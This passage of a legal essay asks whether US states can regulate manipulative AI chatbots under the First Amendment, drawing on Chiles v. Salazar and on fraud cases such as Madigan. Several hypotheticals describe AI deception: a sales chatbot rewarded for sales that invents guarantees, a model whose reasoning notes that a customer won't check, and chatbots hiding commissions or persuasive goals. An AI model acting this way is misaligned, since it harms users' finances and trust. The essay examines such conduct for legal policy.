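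A legislature also could not simply attach a neutral reason to a persuasion trigger. The House report on TikTok recounted five years of official concern about data, but the record behind a persuasion trigger would consist largely of experiments showing that chatbots change people's minds.

### Interests the state can still rely on

States have legal room to act against deception, coercion, harm to children and concealment of who is speaking. A law aimed at any of these would be narrower than a general limit on persuasion.

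Deception is the strongest basis for restricting commercial speech. Breyer pointed to earlier decisions that denied "misleading, deceptive, or aggressive" sales practices even the protection of the intermediate test. Companies will still contest how far regulators can go. The International Center for Law & Economics has told the Federal Trade Commission that the Constitution meaningfully limits how the agency enforces its own rules against deception by AI.

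Coercion requires more than unwelcome pressure. Vermont had found that "a few" doctors felt "coerced and harassed", but Kennedy doubted that a few complaints could support such a broad rule when doctors could turn salespeople away. A chatbot user can likewise close the app. Someone who depends on a companion app may find that much harder than a doctor finds turning away a salesperson, but the state would need evidence of this. A rule against specific threats would be easier for a state to defend, for example one that barred a companion app from threatening to reveal a user's secrets unless she kept paying.

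For children, Thayer proposes accounts, age checks and parental oversight for chatbots, relying on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. These measures would control who uses a chatbot without limiting how persuasive it is. *Paxton* also involved material that states could already keep from minors, which is not true of persuasive speech. Thayer accepts that lawmakers would first have to identify an established power to build on, and suggests the power to protect young consumers from unfair or deceptive practices. Barthold considers bans on AI companions for minors content-based and expects them to fail strict scrutiny.

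A rule against concealment would make a chatbot disclose that it is software, or who is paying for its advice. Such a rule adds information without removing any argument, and Barthold, who opposes most regulation of AI speech, agrees that states have some leeway to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial dealings. That leeway may be shrinking. According to Lawfare, courts usually reviewed such requirements leniently until a 2018 Supreme Court decision about pregnancy centres made the legal standard less certain. More recently, the AI company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data. A judge left the law in force during the challenge, but LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the judge examined it more closely than courts traditionally have and warned that xAI might eventually win.

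The disclosures that are easiest to defend in court may also be the least effective. In the experiments described earlier, warnings about manipulative tactics weakened a chatbot's influence, but AI labels did not. A company would dispute a notice that "this message is exploiting your fear," and a court might not accept it as uncontroversial, because it states a judgment rather than a fact such as "this chatbot is paid a commission."

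## Chiles v. Salazar: treatment that consists only of talk

Vermont had defended its law partly by calling the sale of prescription records commerce. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado made a bolder claim, that a counsellor's conversation with a client was conduct because it was a medical treatment. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that claim on 31 March 2026. A legislature that wanted to regulate a model's persuasion as conduct would need a similar argument.

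### Colorado's ban and Kaley Chiles

Conversion therapy is an attempt to change a gay or transgender person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Practitioners once used electric shocks or made patients vomit, but most now rely on talk. In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counsellors from practising it on minors by any method. The ban covered efforts to change a client's behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. Counsellors could still offer acceptance and support to clients exploring their identity, and assist those going through gender transition. A counsellor who broke the rule risked a fine, probation or the loss of her licence. Colorado said it was responding to a mental health crisis among teenagers and to evidence linking the therapy to depression and suicide attempts.

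Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, treats her clients only by talking with them. She said she let them set the goals. Some were content with their sexuality and wanted help with family or social problems, while others, including minors, hoped to reduce attractions they did not want. Before the state had disciplined her, she brought an as-applied challenge, which asks a court to block a law in one person's situation without striking down the whole law. She did not object to the ban on physical methods.

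A federal trial judge and the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states, ruled for Colorado. They accepted that the ban limited what Chiles could say, but thought it mainly regulated which treatments professionals may provide and burdened speech only incidentally. Colorado therefore needed only a rational reason for the ban, the easiest test to pass.

### Why the label did not help

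Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had warned against the "covert manipulation" argument in the TikTok case, wrote for the majority. He reasoned that Chiles only spoke, and that Colorado calling her speech a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality" did not turn it into conduct. "The First Amendment is no word game," he wrote. Teaching and protesting are activities too, he reasoned, so a government that could relabel therapy could also relabel them to silence its critics.

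Gorsuch relied on two earlier decisions. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state had charged Paul Cohen with disturbing the peace because he walked through a courthouse in a jacket with an obscene slogan against the military draft. People often disturb the peace by brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups. Its challengers wanted to teach such groups to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. In both cases the government said its law was about conduct, but the Court looked at how the law applied to the challengers and found that it restricted their speech because of its content.

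The law in *Holder* survived demanding review because the justices accepted that even peaceful training could strengthen a terrorist group. The government in that case could point to terrorism as the harm, whereas Colorado could point only to what happened to clients after they had listened to a counsellor.

Chiles's licence did not weaken her rights either. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the 2018 decision about pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court had refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. States could still require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and could regulate professional conduct in ways that burden speech only incidentally. Colorado relied on its power to regulate conduct.

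The majority also found the ban viewpoint-based because it let Chiles help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it, even if he asked her to. The justices sent the case back, without striking down the ban, because the lower courts had not applied a strict enough test.

### Two questions about speech and conduct

Colorado had argued that its ban was mostly about conduct, since it also covered electric shocks. Gorsuch replied that the proportion does not matter. To decide whether a law burdens speech only as a side effect of regulating conduct, a court asks two questions:

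- Does the law restrict the speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct?
- Does the law restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content?

A law can avoid strict scrutiny if it passes either test. A ban on offering contraband for sale passes the test about unlawful conduct, because the offer is part of an illegal deal. Kennedy's example in *Sorrell*, a ban on outdoor fires, passes the test about content.

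Colorado's ban failed both tests. The state's lawyer conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give, and the state did not dispute that clients could lawfully act on it. The ban also depended on what she said, because it allowed her to encourage clients in only one direction.

The rule on speech integral to unlawful conduct comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union in Missouri wanted an ice company to stop selling to non-union pedlars. The company refused because such an agreement would have broken the state's law against restraint of trade, and the union then picketed. The Supreme Court let Missouri stop the picketing because its immediate purpose was to make the company commit a crime.

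In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Neither Party*, Volokh explains why the crime has to be separate from the speech. If a legislature could ban some speech and then call it integral to the offence of speaking, it could ban any speech. Volokh would accept three kinds of unlawful act as the separate crime: physical behaviour, an agreement such as a price-fixing conspiracy, or speech that is already unprotected for another reason. He criticises a Massachusetts court for reasoning that online harassment involves conduct because the harasser uses the internet. By that logic, he writes, a newspaper article is conduct because a printing press puts ink on paper. Bambauer and Volokh note in their discussion of the decision that the majority cited his brief.

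Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had misread the earlier cases on incidental burdens. She accused the federal government, which supported Chiles, of confusing "integral" with "incidental", and she found the majority's theory similar but narrower. She thought courts should ask what the state is mainly trying to do. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court had let Pennsylvania require doctors to tell patients about the risks of abortion, because the requirement affected doctors' speech only as part of the practice of medicine. Jackson thought Colorado had likewise set out to stop a harmful treatment, and that it made no difference whether a professional delivered it with a scalpel or with words.

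Her approach would have been better for a state that wanted to regulate manipulation. The state could say that its main purpose was to prevent financial loss or refused medical care, whereas under the majority's approach a good purpose is not enough.

### The questions applied to a manipulation threshold

Suppose a state adopted Google's definition and barred developers from releasing a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Even if the statute called this a "hazardous capability" and listed it beside cyberattacks, a court applying *Chiles* would probably give the label little weight. It would look at how the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, which a chatbot with no access to other software does only by writing to them.

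A state could not protect a provision on manipulation by listing it beside cyberattacks, since a developer could do as Chiles did and challenge only that provision. The state could correctly reply that most of its statute dealt with code and weapons, but it would lose for the same reason that Colorado lost when it mentioned electric shocks. The developer might also be able to sue before facing a penalty, as Chiles could because she wanted to keep speaking as she had before and the state refused to promise not to enforce the law against her. A successful as-applied challenge would leave the cyber trigger in force, so the risk to the rest of the statute is small.

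The threshold would also be hard to defend as content-neutral. A rule requiring developers to store a model's weights securely applies regardless of what the model writes. But a manipulation score measures what readers do after understanding the words, so a model that produced the same number of random words would score close to zero. Volokh would call the threshold a restriction on speech because of what the speech communicates, even if the statute never mentioned a topic.

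That leaves the connection to unlawful conduct, which most of the behaviour in the experiments lacked. Participants signed petitions, gave part of a bonus to charity or asked to see an adviser. The widow may legally move her savings, and a patient may legally refuse chemotherapy. Chiles's opponents accused her of persuading people to do something lawful that turns out badly.

A legislature could choose different behaviour, such as recruiting "money mules", people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. Criminals often recruit them through friendly online conversations. Testers could measure how readily a model takes on this task and how well it performs with volunteers in a simulation. If the model then recruited a real person, its messages would be close to criminal solicitation, which the Court treats as unprotected under *Giboney*. Encouraging suicide is harder to classify,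 because suicide is generally not a crime, although courts have convicted people for urging it.

Even a threshold based on crimes could justify only modest requirements. In *Giboney*, the Court let Missouri stop one picket line with one unlawful aim. A state that blocked a model's release because it was good at recruiting money mules would also block its conversations about gardening and tax returns, which have no connection to any crime. The same skill at winning a stranger's trust could help a charity as well as a fraudster. A duty to make the model refuse to recruit mules, and to test that it does, would match the unlawful conduct much more closely than a ban on release. Volokh also cautions that speech can be protected even if it indirectly makes crime more likely, so the state would need more than a general worry that persuasive models help criminals.

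### Manipulation as a new unprotected category

Colorado also argued that even if its ban did restrict speech, states had always been free to forbid substandard medical care, including care that consists of talk. It asked the Court to recognise this as a tradition overlooked in earlier cases.

The test for such claims comes from *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on commercial depictions of animal cruelty. The government had proposed weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society. The justices refused and said that a category is unprotected only if the country has a long tradition of treating it that way, even if courts had not yet recognised that tradition. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch called this a "daunting burden" and also required the tradition to be specific. A state cannot combine several narrow rules, such as those against fraud and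 defamation, into a broad power over false statements, as the federal government tried to do in the military honours case.

He then considered Colorado's evidence item by item. Licensing laws have traditionally controlled who may practise and what training they need, without dictating opinions, and the earliest state bill to license counsellors dated only from 1976. Informed-consent laws require doctors to speak, but in connection with a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's consent. Malpractice suits can punish bad advice, but the patient must prove that the professional breached a duty of care and that the breach caused an injury. Colorado could discipline Chiles without proof that anyone had been hurt. Its ban also did not let clients consent to an unorthodox treatment, as malpractice law sometimes does.

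Jackson read the history differently. She wrote that licensing of doctors in America began in 1639 and that nineteenth-century courts held doctors liable for what they said as well as what they did. Rules about professionals' advice to patients predate the counselling profession. Jackson and the majority disagreed partly about how closely an old rule must resemble a new one, and the majority required a close resemblance.

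A state that wanted manipulation added to the list would probably start with undue influence. That doctrine is old enough, but courts have used it to undo transfers of property, not to punish or forbid what someone said. Combining undue influence with fraud and extortion into a general category called manipulation would repeat the mistake the federal government made with false statements. A long tradition also counts against the state, because preachers and politicians have used fear and guilt, both on Google DeepMind's list of manipulative cues, since before the country was founded.

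A much narrower category might do better, such as deliberately exploiting a dependent person's trust to get her property. Courts have long recognised this kind of exploitation, and the category could cover the widow's chatbot if it had cut her off from her family. It would not cover elections or vaccines. Fraud, which Gorsuch named among the surviving exceptions, is another such narrow rule.

Gorsuch thought that the strict requirements of proof in malpractice law leave speakers more freedom, because someone who has harmed nobody need not fear liability. A capability threshold leaves even less freedom than Colorado's ban did, since it applies before anyone in the public has used the model. A suit by an injured user would be much closer to malpractice, although she would still have to show that a company owed her a duty of care.

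### How a manipulation law could differ from Colorado's

The most promising difference is that a manipulation law could be neutral between opinions. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but added that a content-based law that took no side would raise "a different and more difficult question". She pointed out that the Court does not always apply strict scrutiny to such laws. In 2024, for instance, it declined to do so for a restriction on trademarks. In her view, strict scrutiny is for laws that create a "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot", which neutral rules on what doctors and counsellors say may not do.

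Kagan gave no examples of her own but wrote that Jackson's list of endangered regulations contained quite a few, without saying which. One rule on that list, also from Colorado, forbids counsellors to exercise "undue influence on the client". It seems a good candidate because a counsellor could break it while pushing a client towards any conclusion. If Kagan and Sotomayor would accept that rule, they might also accept one against a chatbot that uses a lonely user's dependence to control the user's decisions.

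Jackson doubted that such neutrality exists. She argued that a board that disciplines a therapist for failing to serve a client's "best interests" has to decide what the therapist should have said, and that this decision expresses a view. She was defending regulation, but a developer could use the same argument to attack it. If a statute banned "excessive" appeals to fear, an official would have to decide how much fear of immigration or climate change was reasonable. A test like the one by Kowal and colleagues would not be neutral even as written, because it includes a list of harmful conclusions.

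Kagan's approach also lacks five votes. The other six justices in the majority did not join her opinion, and Gorsuch restated the general rule that content-based laws face strict scrutiny. Counting Jackson, three justices might review a neutral manipulation law less strictly, at least in a medical setting.

The cases also differ in consent. Gorsuch described Chiles's clients as interested and consenting, and they had chosen their own goals. Participants in the Google DeepMind experiments did not know that Gemini had a hidden goal, and the widow did not know about the commission. A law aimed at hidden goals would therefore protect the choice that Chiles said she respected. But neither of the Court's two questions concerned consent, and the widow did choose to ask the chatbot for advice. Colorado's ban protected only minors, and the Court still required a stricter test, so a limit on persuading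 children may not be easy to defend.

A chatbot also differs from the counsellor in *Chiles* as a speaker. Gorsuch wrote of a right that belongs to "every American" and called the spoken word perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech. A model is not an American and has no opinions to express in a counselling room. If Salib is right that nobody speaks through a model's output, *Chiles* has little to do with chatbots. The case matters much more if protection is based on the rights of readers, because clients had asked for the conversations that Colorado banned. The justices had no reason to choose between these positions because the counsellor was human.

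Jackson's reasoning would not extend easily to chatbots either. Her exception covers speech by a healthcare professional, within their expertise, to treat a patient. She justified it partly by saying that patients cannot sort through medical debates themselves and need someone bound by professional standards. Users are in a similar position when a chatbot gives them dozens of factual claims in 15 minutes. But a general-purpose chatbot has no licence and no agreed standard of care, so a state would have to create the standard before enforcing it.

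### Later cases

Technology companies began citing *Chiles* within days. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes how RealPage used it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and New York has banned software that does this by pooling landlords' price data. In a letter to the court on 3 April, RealPage argued that the ban restricted advice and quoted Gorsuch's line about word games. New York had already argued that computer code is not subject to strict scrutiny because of its "functionality", the argument that had worked against DeCSS. It now added that its ban concerned speech integrally related to unlawful conduct, since conspiracies to restrain trade are illegal whoever arranges them. The judge had not ruled by mid-July.

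A state defending a persuasion law could reasonably model its argument on New York's reply, but its persuasion threshold would have no existing offence to rely on. Price-fixing was a crime long before anyone wrote software for it, whereas there is no comparable offence of persuading too many people.

In April xAI sued over a Colorado statute against discrimination by AI systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions. It made an argument much like RealPage's, and added that the statute was viewpoint-based because it exempted systems that increase diversity. Colorado repealed the provisions in May, which left the future of the suit unclear. Graves and colleagues also report a case that does not involve AI but is closer to persuasion. California forbids public employers to "deter or discourage" their workers from joining a union, and Shasta County has cited *Chiles* against the rule on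 appeal. The rule concerns the effect of speech on listeners, as a manipulation threshold does, but it restricts only one side, which a well-drafted threshold would not do.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, reads the decision broadly. Its *SCOTUS to Colorado* argues that states can no longer defend limits on AI recommendations as rules about "business conduct". In May, NetChoice (2026) also quoted *Chiles* in a complaint against Minnesota, which requires warnings on social media. NetChoice is right that a new label won't save a law, but its reading leaves out the two questions, under which a rule is still allowed if it has a real tie to a crime or a reason unrelated to content.

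Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that the decision would affect more than bans on conversion therapy and could weaken states' defence of other medical rules. The Supreme Court has been slower to extend it. A drone pilot in North Carolina wanted to sell aerial maps without a surveyor's licence, and the Fourth Circuit had upheld the licensing law in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the appeals judge saw no sign that the maps would be "unpopular or dissenting speech" and thought the law protected consumers from costly mistakes. According to MG+M's *Drones, Maps and the First Amendment*, the justices declined to hear the pilot's appeal on 20 April 2026, along with a similar one from the Ninth Circuit. Declining an appeal is not a ruling, but the justices also chose not to send the cases back for reconsideration in light of *Chiles*, which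 they had decided three weeks earlier.

Speech challenges to AI laws have not succeeded automatically since March, either. Minnesota lets regulators fine companies $500,000 for each violation of a law against tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued in July, and in September a federal judge allowed the state to enforce the law while the case continues (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The judge called the constitutional issues complex but stressed that nobody disputed the harm. These images harm the person depicted whether or not they convince anyone of anything. A state defending a manipulation threshold would have to show harm that occurs only after the victims have been convinced.

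## Fraud: from fundraising limits to Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates

Fraud also harms people only after someone has convinced them, yet states may punish it without passing strict scrutiny, so it is the obvious legal model for a rule on persuasive AI. But a state probably cannot pick a number, such as a persuasion score, and treat every speaker above it as a likely fraudster. The Supreme Court struck down three fundraising laws of that kind in the 1980s. In 2003 it let a state sue over the same sort of abuse because the state accused the fundraisers of particular lies.

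### Three limits on fundraising

The three laws applied to people who raise money for charity. The First Amendment protects their appeals because a request for money usually comes with an argument for a cause. Lawmakers suspected that some fundraisers kept most of what they collected while donors assumed it went to the needy. Officials can rarely hear what a canvasser says, but they can read accounts, so all three laws relied on the accounts for signs of fraud. The Court summarised the three cases in its 2003 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

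Schaumburg, a village outside Chicago, let charities solicit only if they used at least 75 per cent of their receipts directly for charitable purposes, which excluded salaries and overheads. An environmental group that used paid canvassers challenged the ordinance and won, in *Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980). The justices agreed that preventing fraud was a substantial interest but thought the 75 per cent rule served it "only peripherally". A group whose own staff do its charitable work, such as research and campaigning, will spend heavily on salaries.

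Maryland capped fundraising expenses at 25 per cent of the money raised, though officials could waive the cap if it would effectively stop a charity from raising money. The Supreme Court struck down the law despite the waiver in *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984). The justices found that the statute could not distinguish charities with high costs because their appeals are also advocacy from those with high costs because they are wasteful or dishonest. They said the law rested on the "fundamentally mistaken premise" that expensive fundraising is a reliable sign of fraud.

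North Carolina tried a more flexible limit on professional fundraisers' fees. It treated a fee of up to 20 per cent as reasonable. Between 20 and 35 per cent, the state could challenge the fee by showing that the campaign did not involve advocacy or spreading information. Above 35 per cent, the law presumed that the fee was unreasonable, and the fundraiser had to justify it. Even if the fundraiser rebutted that presumption, a judge or jury could still find the fee unreasonable. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), the Court refused to let the state make speakers prove case by case that their fees were reasonable, based on a "loose inference" that a fee might be too high. It expected the risk of litigation to discourage fundraisers, especially those working for small or unpopular charities.

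*Riley* also struck down a rule requiring fundraisers to tell every potential donor, before asking for money, what share of the previous year's donations had reached the charity. The justices accepted a milder rule requiring fundraisers to disclose that they are professionals. A donor could then ask about the percentage, and state law required the fundraiser to answer.

A limit on fundraising costs can block honest appeals and allow fraudulent ones. A new charity that spends $60,000 of its first $100,000 telling people about a neglected disease would have broken the Schaumburg and Maryland limits without misleading anyone. A fundraiser who keeps a tenth of the donations but invents the sick children in his appeal would have complied with both. Speakers could not defend themselves by proving that everything they said was true. The Court called these laws "prophylactic", meaning preventive,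 and in each case pointed to narrower measures the government could have taken, such as prosecuting false statements or publishing charities' accounts.

### The veterans' charity

In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the US Supreme Court considered Illinois's case against two fundraising companies accused of making false statements. The companies, both owned by one man, telephoned people on behalf of VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans. Their contract let them keep 85 per cent of what Illinois donors gave. Between July 1987 and the end of 1995, they collected about $7.1 million and passed on about $1.1 million to the charity.

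The fee was far above any of the earlier limits, but the state's complaint was mostly about what the callers had told people. Forty-four donors gave sworn statements. One said that when she asked how much of her money would go to fundraising, the caller told her that "90% or more goes to the vets". Another said she was told that none of her money would pay for labour because all the members were volunteers. Callers also named specific uses for the money, including Thanksgiving food baskets, job training and help with rent for disabled veterans.

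The Illinois courts dismissed the fraud claims before trial because they thought *Riley* and the two earlier cases barred such claims. The courts worried that every fundraiser in the state would have to defend its fees whenever an attorney general thought them too high. Charities shared this worry. Public Citizen's *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* describes a brief that the consumer group and 175 other non-profits filed about fraud suits in which an official decides after the fact that a charity's costs were excessive.

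The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the earlier decisions had left room for suits over misleading statements. A fundraiser who simply fails to mention a high fee has not committed fraud. But the state may use the fee as evidence that a fundraiser's statement was false, for example if a caller promised that 90 cents of a donor's dollar would go to veterans and only 15 cents did. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, added that the suit would have failed if the callers had said only that donations would be used for charitable purposes and the state's only evidence had been the 85 per cent fee.

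The justices decided only that the case could go ahead. To win it, Illinois would have had to prove each of these elements:

- The fundraisers made a false statement about a material fact, meaning one that would matter to the donor's decision.
- They knew that it was false.
- They intended to mislead the donor.
- They succeeded.

Illinois also had to prove them by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

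These requirements protect honest speakers because most mistakes and exaggerations fail at least one of them. A volunteer who misremembers a percentage doesn't know that it is wrong. A caller who says the charity does "wonderful work" has not stated a fact that anyone can check. A donor who recognises a lie and gives nothing has not been deceived. Because the state has to prove its case, a fundraiser doesn't have to show that its fee was fair, as North Carolina had required. Ginsburg also mentioned Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose paid callers warn people about drunk driving on every call. The group could spend much of its money on calls and still describe its mission truthfully, because the calls are part of the mission.

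### False statements that take nothing from anyone

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a law that punished a lie without requiring the other elements of fraud. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a holder of the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. The Stolen Valor Act, a federal law, made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, even if the liar gained nothing and no one believed him.

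Six justices voted to strike the law down. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them that the government could still punish people who lie to obtain money or something else of value, such as a job. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but reached the same result. He pointed out that most laws against lying contain some limit, such as requiring proof that the lie harmed an identifiable person. Congress rewrote the offence in 2013 so that it covers people who falsely claim certain medals to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

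A chatbot can therefore deceive someone without defrauding him, so a measure of deception doesn't necessarily measure fraud. Suppose a companion app tells a man that it grew up in Lisbon. If he believes it, the app has deceived him in the sense that researchers use, but nobody has taken anything from him. If the app then asks him for $200 for a ticket to visit him, the story becomes part of a fraud.

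### A persuasion score as a limit on costs

A capability threshold for persuasion resembles Schaumburg's 75 per cent rule. In both cases, the government chooses a number in advance because it is easier to check than what speakers say in millions of conversations. It then restricts everyone on the wrong side of the number, including those who tell the truth.

Fundraising costs and persuasion scores also fail as measures of deception for similar reasons. A charity may have high costs because it informs people, and a model may have a high persuasion score because it does the same, since supplying facts was the most effective strategy in the British political experiments. A model that convinces only one person in 500 of an imaginary government guarantee would score low enough to pass almost any test of persuasive power, but a criminal who sent its messages to a million people could defraud 2,000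 of them.

Some instructions made models both more persuasive and less accurate, so a drafter might argue that persuasion and falsehood are more closely connected in chatbots than costs and fraud are in charities. But the falsehoods did not seem to be what convinced people, and an inaccurate model is not necessarily dishonest. A court could reasonably find the same mistaken premise here as in the Maryland case.

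The Court has already considered the usual ways of softening a threshold. A statute could let a developer apply for an exemption, as Maryland's did for fundraisers. It could also let a developer whose model scores too high make a safety case, as Google does voluntarily at its critical levels. That is a sensible procedure for a private company, but as a legal requirement for models that are too persuasive, it would look a lot like North Carolina's law, which made a fundraiser charging more than 35 per cent show that it was behaving reasonably.

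Testers could give a model a product to sell, tell it about a serious defect, and count how often it assures customers that the product has no such defect. That rate might be a better measure than a persuasion score because it comes much closer to the first two elements of fraud: the model denies a defect it has been told about. The Court has not ruled out all use of numbers. In *Riley* it left open whether a percentage might serve "in part" as a test for fraud, and in *Madigan* it noted that it had never treated one as decisive. A high rate of false assurances could therefore be useful evidence in a lawsuit, or a reason to test a model further, even if it could not justify a ban.

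### The case for a duty to test

Supporters of thresholds can object that the comparison is unfair, because Schaumburg kept canvassers from going door to door, while a law that only required developers to measure and report how persuasive their models are would not stop any conversations.

The fundraising cases support this argument. By the time of *Madigan*, almost every state required charities and professional fundraisers to register and file reports on their costs, and many states put the reports online. The Illinois fundraisers did not challenge such rules. In *Riley*, the Court suggested that a state could publish the figures itself instead of making fundraisers recite them. Requiring a developer to file a persuasion score with a state agency is roughly like requiring a charity to file its accounts, while requiring its chatbot to announce the score at the start of every conversation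 is closer to what North Carolina required of fundraisers in *Riley*.

But companies can challenge reporting duties too. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, because the state collected far more than it needed to investigate fraud. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Those reports forced companies to take positions on contested questions. A duty to report an average shift in opinion on a 100-point scale should be easier to defend, because that is a more neutral fact. A duty to report the number of "manipulative" replies is harder to defend, because someone must first decide whether, for example, an appeal to fear was excessive.

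The cost of testing also matters. Google can afford an experiment with 10,000 participants, but a university group that releases a free model probably can't, and the Court in *Riley* was particularly concerned about small speakers. A legislature could address this by covering only the largest developers, as the state transparency laws do. The argument for testing is strongest when the test leads only to a report. If a high score delays a model's release, the duty to test becomes the first step of a restriction on speech, and the state has to defend that restriction.

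### Three conversations

The elements of fraud are easier to apply to particular exchanges than to models. In the first of three examples, a man who runs a fake brokerage has a chatbot sell shares in a lithium mine that does not exist, and a retired teacher sends him $20,000. In the second, the widow's chatbot recommends a real fund by describing its three best years. Everything it tells her is accurate, but it leaves out its own commission and the two years in which the fund lost money. In the third, a voter asks a chatbot about a ballot measure on rent control. The chatbot argues against it and cites a study of 40 cities that nobody carried out. He is convinced and votes no.

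| Element | Invented mine | One-sided pitch | Made-up study |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of a material fact | Yes | No, unless the context makes a true statement misleading | Yes, if the study affected his decision |
| Knowledge that it is false | The man knows | The company knows what the pitch leaves out | Probably nobody knows |
| Intent to mislead | Yes | Possibly | Only if someone wanted invented evidence |
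| Listener deceived | Yes | Possibly, about the fund's overall record | Yes |
| Loss of money or property | $20,000 | Whatever she loses in the fund | None |

The mine scheme is ordinary fraud, and the chatbot may make it easier to prove. Illinois had to rely on donors' memories of telephone calls. A chatbot usually leaves a transcript, and the man's instructions to it may also survive.

The widow has a much weaker claim under *Madigan*, because failing to mention a commission is not fraud by itself. Her claim would be stronger if she asked, "Do you make anything from this?" and the chatbot replied that it was only there to help her. That reply would be a misleading statement about something that matters to her decision, much like the caller's answer about the 90 per cent. The company would still have to know that its chatbot was giving such answers. This rule protects careful customers more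 than trusting ones, which is unfortunate because the worry is that chatbots exploit trust.

States can protect the widow with more than fraud law. In *Riley*, the Court gave fundraisers strong protection from forced disclosures because it treated charitable appeals as fully protected speech. A sales pitch for an investment is commercial speech, so a state can more easily require the chatbot to disclose its commission. Financial advisers may also owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and a company that gives personal investment advice through a chatbot could owe the same duty.

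The invented study is the most troubling of the three for elections, and fraud law is least useful against it. The voter has lost no money or property, and under *Alvarez* the state needs more than a falsehood to punish speech. If the chatbot had used the study to get $50 from him for the campaign against rent control, he would have lost money, but the state would still have to find somebody who knew the study was fake.

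### The knowledge of users, developers and models

The Illinois fundraisers could not plausibly deny knowing their own fee. The mental state requirement is difficult to apply to a chatbot's lie because the person who benefits from the lie, the company that built the model and the software that wrote the sentence are separate.

The simplest case is a user who sets out to deceive someone. The man with the fake mine commits fraud even if he never reads the messages, just as he would if he had an unsuspecting secretary post his letters. Courts have begun to reason this way about AI agents in other areas. Techdirt's *9th circuit* coverage reports that the appeals court held in August 2026 that, under the federal hacking law, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt adds that the hard part is working out which person.

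Developers usually know that their models are sometimes wrong, but not that a particular statement is false. Newspaper editors similarly know that some of next year's articles will contain errors, and we don't call that fraud. The case is different when a company writes a false guarantee into its chatbot's instructions, because an employee chose to lie.

Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot by rewarding it for completed sales. Its testers find that the chatbot invents guarantees in 4 per cent of conversations, and the company releases it anyway because sales are up by a third. No employee told it to lie, but the company knows that it does and profits from it. *Madigan* doesn't settle whether that is enough for fraud liability. Illinois argued that some suits against fundraisers should require less strict proof of what the speaker knew, but the justices declined to decide because the complaint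 alleged actual knowledge. A state would probably argue that the company was reckless, which the Supreme Court accepted as sufficient for punishing threats in *Counterman v. Colorado*.

If liability depends on knowledge, a developer that tests whether its sales chatbot invents guarantees creates evidence against itself, while a less careful competitor that skips the test can truthfully say it did not know. A legal duty to test would remove that advantage. Giving companies knowledge they cannot later deny is a better reason for testing than the hope of finding a score above which models are too dangerous to release. This reason applies only to tests for specific falsehoods, because a company that learns its model is very persuasive does not learn whether anything the model says is false.

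The model's own knowledge currently has no legal standing, since nobody can sue a model and it owns nothing a court could take. It may still be useful as evidence. If a model's written reasoning included a note that the fund had no guarantee but the customer was unlikely to check, a jury would want to know whether anyone at the company had seen such notes before.

Other areas of law avoid the problem by requiring less proof. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found the airline negligent, so he did not have to prove that anyone had lied. American consumer protection laws often do not require proof of intent either, and some do not require proof that anyone was deceived. Such laws are tolerable in commerce, where companies know their products better than customers do and speech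 has weaker protection. A state that applies the same relaxed standards to political speech gives up the features that made fraud law acceptable to the Court.

### California's election deepfakes

California did this in 2024. That July, Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris with the word "parody" in its title. An AI imitation of her voice called her a "deep state puppet" and boasted of hiding her incompetence. Elon Musk reposted the video, which gained more than 100 million views according to Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group that represents other challengers to the resulting laws. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills.

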